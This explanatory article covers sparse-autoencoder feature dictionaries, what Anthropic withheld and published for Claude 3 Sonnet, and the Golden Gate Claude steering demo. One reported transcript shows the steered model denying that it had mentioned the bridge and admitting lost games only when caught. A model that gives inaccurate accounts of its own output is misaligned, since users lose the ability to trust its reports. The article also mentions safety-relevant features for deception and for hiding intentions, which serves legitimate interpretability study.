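# Published feature visualizations and withheld dictionaries for closed AI models

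## What a feature dictionary is and which parts of it can be published

A feature dictionary is a set of learned weights that translates the internal numbers of a language model into a list of features, many of which match concepts that people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a mistake in computer code. Researchers train dictionaries as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output. Each dictionary works for only one model, and usually for only one of its layers.

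In May 2024 Anthropic published web pages showing millions of features of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. In June OpenAI published similar pages for GPT-4. Both models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send them text and read the replies, but the companies do not publish the weights. Neither company published its dictionary's weights either, so visitors could see which texts activated a feature but could not compute that feature on their own text. How much this withholds depends on what a dictionary consists of.

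### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with the input text, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, every token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum, which in shortened notation is

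$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) Each layer only adds to the vector, so a snapshot taken halfway through is the sum of $h_0$ and the outputs of every layer in the first half of the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Anthropic's pages, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took their snapshots of Claude at the middle layer. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the perceptron layers, so training the dictionary took less compute.

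Reading a model by examining its neurons, the single units inside the perceptrons, one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Knowing that it is active is not enough to tell which of the four kinds of text is present.

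The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. The directions cannot all be at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many that nearly are, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in very small networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions.

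Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

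In practice, a feature's direction usually doesn't closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of their Claude features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for feature directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It is a two-layer network trained to reproduce an activation vector through a very wide middle layer whose values are almost all zero. The units of that middle layer are the features. Writing for general readers, Anthropic compared neurons to letters, features to words, and a whole internal state to a sentence.

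Templeton and colleagues write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector of one token, which holds $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of features. They first rescale the vectors so that their average squared length equals $D$. The encoder then computes how strongly feature $i$ is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

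The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $F$ rows of $D$ numbers each. Row $i$ is a template for feature $i$, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points the same way as the row. The bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is added to this dot product, so a negative bias works as a threshold. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either off or at some positive strength.

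The decoder goes the other way, from strengths back to a vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $D$ rows and $F$ columns. Column $i$, written $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, the vector that this feature contributes to the sum. The decoder always adds a fixed vector, $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$. The encoder and decoder together make up the dictionary.

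The encoder estimates the strength of each feature in an activation vector with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff. With only the decoder, one would have to search its directions for the smallest set that adds up to the vector, and repeat the search for every token. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact version of this search is NP-hard. The encoder's result is approximate and depends on the encoder used, since a different way of searching the same directions can return different strengths.

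Training sets all these numbers by making the following loss small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_1\rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_F\rVert\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strength, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty, and this pushes most features to exactly zero on any one token. The second term includes the length of the decoder column because otherwise training could halve every strength and double every column, which would give the same reconstruction with half the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use a variant called TopK, which drops the second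 term and keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples where a model's representations are not linear. A dictionary will still return a list of features in those cases.

Real dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of dictionaries for the Qwen models, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run their weights). Its dictionary for a single layer of Qwen3-8B has $D$ = 4,096 and $F$ = 65,536, so each of the dictionary's two matrices holds about 268 million numbers.

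### A dictionary with two dimensions and three features

A dictionary small enough to work by hand has $D$ = 2 and $F$ = 3. Let the encoder rows be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of −3.5, −4.5 and 0. Let the decoder columns equal the encoder rows, with no decoder bias, and skip the rescaling. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so this is superposition in miniature. Now take a token whose activation vector is $\mathbf{x}$ = (3.1, 4). The encoder gives

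$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3.1 - 3.5) = 0$$

$$f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 4.5) = 0$$

$$f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\times3.1 + 0.8\times4) = 5.06$$

Only the third feature is active. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by its strength, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ = 5.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.036, 4.048). The error is $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ = (0.064, −0.048).

Strengths of 3.1 and 4 on the first two features, and zero on the third, would have reconstructed $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. That answer adds 7.1$\lambda$ to the loss, while the answer with one feature adds 5.06$\lambda$ plus a squared error of 0.0064. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.003, the one-feature answer has the lower loss because of the sparsity term, even though it is slightly less accurate.

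Steering, also called clamping, sets one feature to a chosen strength while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the reconstruction and the error, change one feature's strength in the reconstruction, add the untouched error back, and let the later layers continue from the new vector. They state the chosen strength as a multiple of the highest value that the feature reached on the dictionary's training data. Suppose that for the third feature this maximum is 5.06. Clamping it to ten times the maximum means a strength of 50.6, and the calculation runs:

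$$50.6\times(0.6,\ 0.8) = (30.36,\ 40.48)$$

$$(30.36,\ 40.48) + (0.064,\ -0.048) = (30.424,\ 40.432)$$

There is a shorter route to the same place. Since everything except one term of the sum stays as it was, clamping feature $i$ to strength $c$ amounts to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the example, this is (3.1, 4) + 45.54 × (0.6, 0.8), which again gives (30.424, 40.432). Clamping therefore requires the feature's decoder column, its encoder row and bias to calculate the current strength, and access to the model's activations in the middle of a run. Adding a fixed amount of the direction, whatever the current strength, doesn't require the encoder.

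The error term is tiny here, but it was larger for Claude, where the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A model running on the reconstruction alone would lose the unexplained part.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position of every input, so a feature affected the computation even where the text would not have activated it. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. The encoder never outputs a negative strength, but a negative clamp subtracts the feature's direction. The researchers usually had to exceed the feature's natural range to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while steering moves only one. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

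### What a feature page contains

A feature visualization, or feature page, shows texts on which a feature is active and colours the active tokens by activation strength. Some pages add a label or a list of related features, and the pages by Bricken and colleagues also show how each feature shifts the model's predictions for the next token. Templeton and colleagues chose the texts that activated each feature most, plus random samples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength between the maximum and zero.

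Suppose the third feature of the small dictionary tracks bridges. An invented page for it could show the first two columns of the table below. The third column, which the laboratory keeps private, gives the activation vector at the token in bold.

| Text | Strength | Activation vector (not on the page) |
|---|---|---|
| We walked across the **bridge** at dawn | 5.06 | (3.1, 4) |
| Cables hold up the main **span** | 5.06 | (3.3, 3.85) |
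| Trains cross the valley on a **viaduct** | 2.40 | (2, 1.5) |
| The dentist fitted a **bridge** | 0.20 | (1, −0.5) |

Nobody can work out the encoder from the first two columns, because each strength is a single number computed from two. The first two rows, for example, have different vectors but the same strength. The other two features are off in both rows, so their pages would not distinguish the vectors either. With the third column, recovering the encoder would be easy. The first, third and fourth rows give three equations for the feature's two weights and its bias, and the solution is 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A real model would require at least $D$ + 1 suitable texts per feature. Finding them would not be very hard, but outsiders do not have the activation vectors of a closed model.

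The page reveals even less about the decoder. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder affects them only through the length of each column. Replacing the third decoder column with (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, makes the reconstructions worse but doesn't change any figure on the page.

A list of related features gives some information about the decoder columns, because Templeton and colleagues measure closeness by the angle between them. But even a complete set of angles would not determine the columns, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees turns (a, b) into (−b, a). The first token's vector becomes (−4, 3.1), the third encoder row becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the strength is still 3.2 + 1.86 = 5.06. The rotation changes every row and column of the dictionary without changing any page or angle.

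The same holds for a real transformer if the surrounding weights are rotated to match. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a small model after removing the one step that depended on the choice of coordinates. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the model's loss barely changed. They also found that trained models use their coordinates unevenly. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of 1,280 dimensions carried unusually large values, probably as a side effect of the optimizer. No one could work out the entries of a particular matrix from this general tendency of training.

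Training a new dictionary does not recover the original either. It requires the model's activations, and Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

Feature pages have two further gaps, both about what a feature means. Readers can use a page to judge a feature's specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. They can learn little about its sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, because the page omits texts about bridges on which the feature stayed at zero. Features do miss instances of their concept. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that one word fires instead. The page also doesn't show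 whether the feature affects what the model writes. A feature could respond to bridges every time and have no effect on the output, which is why Templeton and colleagues relied on steering as well as example texts.

### What a laboratory can publish

A laboratory that has trained a dictionary can publish any of the following, listed roughly by how much of the underlying system each one discloses.

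1. A written finding is a statement, in a paper or report, that a certain feature exists or that steering it had a certain effect.
2. Feature pages are visualizations of some or all of the dictionary's features, open for anyone to browse.
3. A steered model to chat with is the laboratory's own model behind an ordinary chat window, running with one or more features clamped to strengths that the laboratory has picked.
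4. A steering interface lets users pick the feature and the strength themselves, while the model and the dictionary stay on the laboratory's machines.
5. The decoder, as a file to download, is the matrix of feature directions together with its bias, and anyone who opens it can read the width of the model's residual stream off its shape.
6. The full dictionary is the decoder plus the encoder matrix, the encoder biases and whatever rescaling the activations need first.
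7. The model itself is the file of the language model's own weights, with which anyone can run it and record its activations.

A dictionary is a separate network that somebody has to train, so a company can release a model without one. A publication can also release more for one model than for another. Gao and colleagues released full dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model whose weights were already public, but only a feature viewer for GPT-4. Full dictionaries are now common for open-weight models. Barez and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* added 14 groups of dictionary weights for seven Qwen models, covering every layer of each.

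## Claude 3 Sonnet: public feature pages without the weights

Anthropic's release of 21 May 2024 consisted of written findings and feature pages for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues studied the same version that customers were using at the time, which had already been trained from a text predictor into a chat assistant. Earlier dictionaries had covered much smaller models, such as the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial one.

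### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three dictionaries on the same middle layer and named them 1M, 4M and 34M, after the approximate number of features in each.

| Dictionary | Features | Share dead | Features alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

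A dead feature is one that is never active. The researchers counted a feature as dead if its strength was zero on every token in a sample of ten million. They are a by-product of training. A feature whose strength is zero on all the training text adds nothing to the reconstruction or the sparsity penalty, so training stops changing its weights and it tends to stay at zero.

For the largest dictionary, 35% of 33,554,432 is about 11.7 million living features, which the researchers round to 12 million. The 34M dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one, but only a little over four times as many living features. The test may also wrongly count some rare features as dead, because a feature active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not appearing in a random sample of ten million tokens.

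In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, or fewer than one in 110,000 in the largest. These features reproduced the activations only roughly, leaving up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The typical error could therefore be up to 59% (the square root of 0.35) of the typical distance between an activation vector and the mean.

The larger dictionaries cover more concepts and divide them more finely. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4M has two, and the 34M has eleven. Near these features, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

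Even the 34M dictionary had large gaps. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each name appears in text similar to the training data. A dictionary with $N$ living features had a 50% chance of including a concept that appears slightly less often than once in $N$ tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion living features to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

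A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state could together represent New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

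### What visitors could open

In the web version of the study, a feature's number usually links to a page about that feature. The label 34M/31164353 stands for feature number 31,164,353 in the 34M dictionary. For each feature it highlights, the study shows a few of the 20 texts that activate the feature most, and the linked page has a larger set.

Templeton and colleagues do not say how many features had a public page. According to the paper's credits, three team members scaled the visualizations "to work for millions of features". The examples are not offered as a download either, so a reader who wanted a collection had to gather it page by page. The 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues had a link at the top for browsing all of its features.

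Visitors could also explore maps of related features. Closeness here is the cosine of the angle between two decoder columns:

$$\cos(i,j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

The study measures how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. An interactive map arranges the features on a flat page using UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are farther out, and those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. Two other maps in the study centre on immunology and on inner conflict. A flat map cannot preserve all the angles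 between directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is better for finding related features than for measuring how related they are.

An appendix lists about 90 features that might matter for safety, in groups such as power-seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and the model's representation of itself. Each has a number and a one-line description, mostly written by Claude. The 34M dictionary includes a feature for people biding their time or hiding their intentions and another for engineering viruses to spread more easily. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of such features, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. They also state that their work doesn't show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

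The list was detailed enough for a reader to compare features across dictionaries. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by a researcher whose team had trained similar dictionaries, searches the features listed from the 34M dictionary for counterparts to the 22 listed from the 1M dictionary, and finds them for only seven. The notes cite this result as evidence that the method does not consistently find the same features.

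That conclusion is too strong for the data. The appendix is a selection, so a counterpart could exist in the 34M dictionary without being listed. A commenter on the notes made this objection and gave 80% odds that searching the whole dictionary would find at least some of the missing counterparts. The commenter thought this would require a level of access to the feature browser that only Anthropic could provide.

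### The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature 34M/31164353 is the study's first example. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but a few top examples could be misleading, so Templeton and colleagues also measured specificity. They took about 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to rate how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted each one. A score of 0 meant that the bridge was irrelevant to the whole passage, and 3 meant that the description cleanly identified the highlighted text. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

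Where the feature was strongly active, Opus rated the texts as highly consistent with the description. At lower strengths, the feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers suggest that Claude might use activation strength to represent confidence or to separate central examples from related ones. They also suggest that the dictionary might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the description might be slightly wrong.

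Most activations of the feature are weak, so its name is less accurate than the top examples suggest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that in the published chart, Opus's rating at the feature's median activation was "irrelevant". It gives a rough estimate, read off the chart, that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough for the name to fit.

The feature pages make this hard to notice because they sample evenly across bands of activation strength. Suppose a page shows five texts from each of ten bands, and 90% of the activations fall in the weakest band. Then only five of the 50 texts represent that 90%. A simple remedy, proposed in the notes, is to print each band's share of the activations next to it.

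Templeton and colleagues reasonably answer that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the notes similarly proposed weighting each activation by its strength. If a feature is active at 0.05 on 90 tokens and at 0.8 on ten, those ten tokens account for 64% of its total strength. A name that fits only those ten can therefore describe most of what the feature contributes while being wrong for the other 90 tokens.

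The weak activations hardly matter for steering a model towards the bridge, but they would cause many false alarms if an alarm went off whenever a "code error" feature was active. Raising the alarm's threshold would make it miss some real errors.

The researchers acknowledge that sensitivity was harder to measure. Testing it requires a fair sample of texts about a concept, and they had no unbiased way to generate one. A feature may also represent something narrower than its description, and so miss many texts that seem to fit. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in six languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

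This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the English name. It shows little about how often the feature misses the bridge, since an encyclopedia's opening definition is about the easiest text to test. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's strength at every occurrence. Readers of the feature pages couldn't run that test, though Anthropic easily could have.

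The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. They ranked features by how active they were on a photo of the bridge, after excluding those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features are active on almost any image. The bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco. The researchers chose the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show that the feature can respond to pictures of the bridge, but not how reliably it does.

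When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic soon let the public talk to a version of the model steered this way.

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature because its meaning is easy to state, and they make clear that it isn't representative. To compare features with neurons more fairly, they picked 100 of each at random. For each one, Opus wrote an explanation based on some of the activations, then tried to predict others from the explanation alone. On average, its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. This supports the claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't show that most features mean what their labels suggest.

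### Active features and influential features

A feature page ranks texts by how active the feature is on them, but strong activity is a poor guide to which features affect a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers. They looked for the features that made Claude favour Sacramento over Albany, the most likely alternative.

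The direct method is ablation. It sets one feature to zero at one token, runs the rest of the model and records how the preference for Sacramento changes. Each active feature at each token takes a separate run, so the researchers also used a faster approximation called attribution:

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

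Here $\ell$ is a logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation vector would raise Sacramento's lead fastest. A feature gets a high attribution if it is active and its decoder column points in that direction.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are the facts a person would use to reach the answer. Most would be hard to find by looking at how active they were. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

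The researchers repeated the comparison across all the active features on this prompt and on one about a man who wants to be alone. Attribution's correlation with the ablation effect was about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activity. They call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method mostly found features for the words in the question or answer.

Outsiders could not repeat this experiment on their own prompts, because attribution requires the encoder, the decoder and, to compute the gradient, Claude's weights.

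### Substitute texts

Templeton and colleagues took the texts on the feature pages from two public collections, not from Claude's training data. They used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and The Pile, a large set of texts for training language models, excluding its books3 section. Many of the examples they print are forum comments or lines of film dialogue.

This substitution let Anthropic show examples without showing its training data. It also means that the strongest examples on a page are the strongest in those two collections, and may not include the strongest in the dictionary's own training data. Clamping was measured in multiples of the maximum in that training data, so a reader can't tell from a page exactly how strong "ten times the maximum" was.

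A larger gap is that the collections, like the dictionary's training data, contain none of the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic finetuned Claude. The researchers warn that the pages may therefore not clearly show what a feature does in a chat, which is how most people use the model.

For example, the texts displayed for feature 1M/80091 include interview transcripts and a line by a character in a game, so a reader would probably conclude that the feature tracks speakers in a dialogue. The researchers found that it was also active across a wide variety of prompts in Claude's chat format. When they clamped it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model answered that it was "a person who is here to help you" instead of introducing itself as an AI made by Anthropic. They suspect that the feature is important to Claude's assistant persona, which a reader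 could not have worked out from interview transcripts.

The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and discarded any feature that was also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, AI becoming self-aware, and saying "I'm fine" without meaning it.

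The researchers rightly urge caution about these results. A feature for dangerous AI could be active simply because Claude is about to explain that it is designed to be harmless. To tell whether this is the reason, one would want to see the feature's activity over many real conversations, but the public pages contain no conversations with Claude.

### What Anthropic left out or changed

Most importantly, the study omits the weights of all three dictionaries. It does include the formulas, the training loss and the sparsity coefficient of 5, so another laboratory could use the same method on its own model.

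Templeton and colleagues say three other choices reflect Claude's status as a proprietary model. They do not report the model's size, they leave the units off certain plots, and they use a simplified tokenizer. Without units, readers can see the shape of a curve but not its values. Because the tokenizer is simplified, the highlighted pieces of text may not match the tokens Claude processes.

Without knowing the model's size, readers also can't determine the width of the residual stream or, therefore, how many numbers the dictionaries contain. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated the width at no more than about 30,000, assuming that Claude 3 Sonnet had at most a trillion parameters and the same general design as GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. That would give the smallest dictionary at least 33 features per dimension, compared with eight in most of Anthropic's 2023 work.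 If the width were 12,000, as in GPT-3, the two matrices of the 34M dictionary would hold about 800 billion numbers and those of the 1M dictionary about 25 billion. A commenter guessed that the width was closer to 8,200. These widths are all guesses, but the smallest dictionary would have been a manageable download at any of them.

Anthropic held back much less of the offensive and dangerous material than one might expect. The researchers left features for slurs and hatred out of the main text because the top examples are so offensive, but listed them in the appendix with a content warning. The appendix also includes features for biological weapons and bomb-making. The pages for these features show texts that were already public, not instructions written by Claude.

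The researchers withhold the link for one general feature because its examples "contain rather unpleasant content". The feature is active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. It had the highest attribution for the word "cannot" when someone asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, so it is one of the more interesting features for studying how the model refuses requests. The researchers also removed a real person's name from an error message that Claude invented while they steered it with the code error feature.

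In May 2026 the researchers posted the study to arXiv. In the abstract, they acknowledge that the set of features is incomplete and that there is no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The arXiv version includes neither the encoder and decoder weights nor a link to them.

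## Golden Gate Claude: one steered feature open to the public for a day

On Thursday 23 May 2024, two days after releasing the feature pages, Anthropic opened a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet to everyone on claude.ai, its chat website. Users reached it by clicking a Golden Gate logo on the right-hand side of the page, and its replies kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic took it offline after 24 hours.

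Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), says the model was released to let people "see the impact our interpretability work can have". It told users that the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if they asked how to spend $10. If they asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. A notice under each reply warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

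### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by changing the model's activations while it ran. It used neither of the two more familiar methods, system prompts and finetuning. A system prompt is text that the operator adds to the conversation, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge. Finetuning changes the model's weights by training it on further examples.

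In Templeton and colleagues' implementation, clamping also applies to the user's message. The bridge feature is off on most text, so clamping it adds nearly the same vector at almost every token. A question about pretzels would reach the later layers with a strong bridge signal on every word. This may be why one user complained that the model misread questions as well as steering towards the bridge.

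Anthropic does not appear to have published the steering strength it used for the public demo, and the announcement doesn't give one. In the paper, the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, well below the extremes that turn replies into nonsense, but they don't say that the public version used the same setting. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), an attempt to reproduce the demo, notes that some details of Anthropic's method remain unknown.

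The public version may have been steered at less than ten times the feature's maximum activation. In the paper, the model's output at ten times the maximum identified it as the bridge, whereas at least one user of the public version got a reply that gave its name as Claude and its creator as Anthropic. This evidence is weak, because replies vary from run to run and the website's usual system prompt may have included the model's name.

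### Three conversations

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, recorded two of his requests. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model justified by the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the reply had the usual quantities and numbered steps, but the ingredients included bricks from the bridge and a gallon of seawater, and one step called for a helicopter. It also contained the non-word "divtain", so the steering may have damaged the model's spelling as well as its choice of topic.

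In a longer transcript, riceissa's *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), a user asked the model about its behaviour. The model denied being obsessed with the bridge, then denied having mentioned it in its first reply, which had opened by welcoming the user to the bridge. The user proposed a game in which the model had to go ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. The model agreed and lost three times. In the second round it offered "hints" that it was nowhere near San Francisco, then claimed it hadn't mentioned the city. It admitted each loss only after the user pointed it out, and finally said it might as well embrace the bridge.

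In the third conversation, described in Transformer's news article *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, a user asked for an apple pie recipe that did not mention the bridge. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It started a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over…" and wrote that it could not picture making an apple pie without the bridge. According to Transformer, most of the model's replies showed no such awareness.

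These transcripts are good evidence of what the model could write, but they don't reliably indicate how often it wrote such things, because people tend to save and share the strangest replies. They also can't establish that the model had any access to its altered activations. In the apple pie recipe, the model had already written the sentence about the bridge when it apologized, so it could have found the mistake by reading its own text.

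Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the steering experiments, saw this behaviour and wondered whether a model could detect the steering itself as well as its effects. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) does not count cases like the apple pie as introspection, because a steered model might recognize its obsession "after a few sentences". Lindsey instead asked models whether they detected an injected thought, and looked for answers that identified the concept before it had affected the text. The much later models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The Golden Gate transcripts cannot provide a comparable figure, because they include no trials without steering and no record of the activations.

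### What users could test

Claude 3 Sonnet was in ordinary use at the time, so people could compare its normal replies with the steered ones. A handful of questions was enough to confirm that Anthropic's change had a large effect; a pretzel recipe, for example, called for seawater. Thousands of users also chose their own questions, so they would soon have noticed if steering worked only on the few prompts shown in the paper.

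The steered model's behavior also supports the feature's name. The researchers named the feature from texts that activate it, then turned it up in conversations where it would normally be off. If the name had been badly wrong, the model would probably have talked about something else.

Users had to trust Anthropic's claim that a single feature caused the behavior. A system prompt can also make a chatbot mention a landmark in every reply, and Louapre later found that prompting does this more reliably than steering. The garbled recipe and the lost games look more like the effects of steering than like a model following instructions, but they don't prove that Anthropic used steering.

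Users also could not vary the strength. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes the user who had complained about misread questions as writing, "Wish they gave us a slider for the clamped value". With a slider, users could have found the strengths at which the effect began and the replies became incoherent. They might also have learned whether the feature did anything at the strengths that ordinary text produces. If the public version, like the paper's example, ran well above that range, its replies are weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

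Users couldn't choose another feature, so they couldn't tell whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature was typical. A different feature might have produced some of the same replies. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

A controlled test would also compare the feature with a vector made in a simpler way. The researchers tried this on a small scale, in seven cases that did not include the bridge. They took the average activations on a few texts about a concept, subtracted the average on a few texts without it, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases, and in the other five only the feature was useful. The comparison is biased towards the feature, because the researchers picked cases where steering with it had already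 succeeded. They leave a rigorous comparison to future work.

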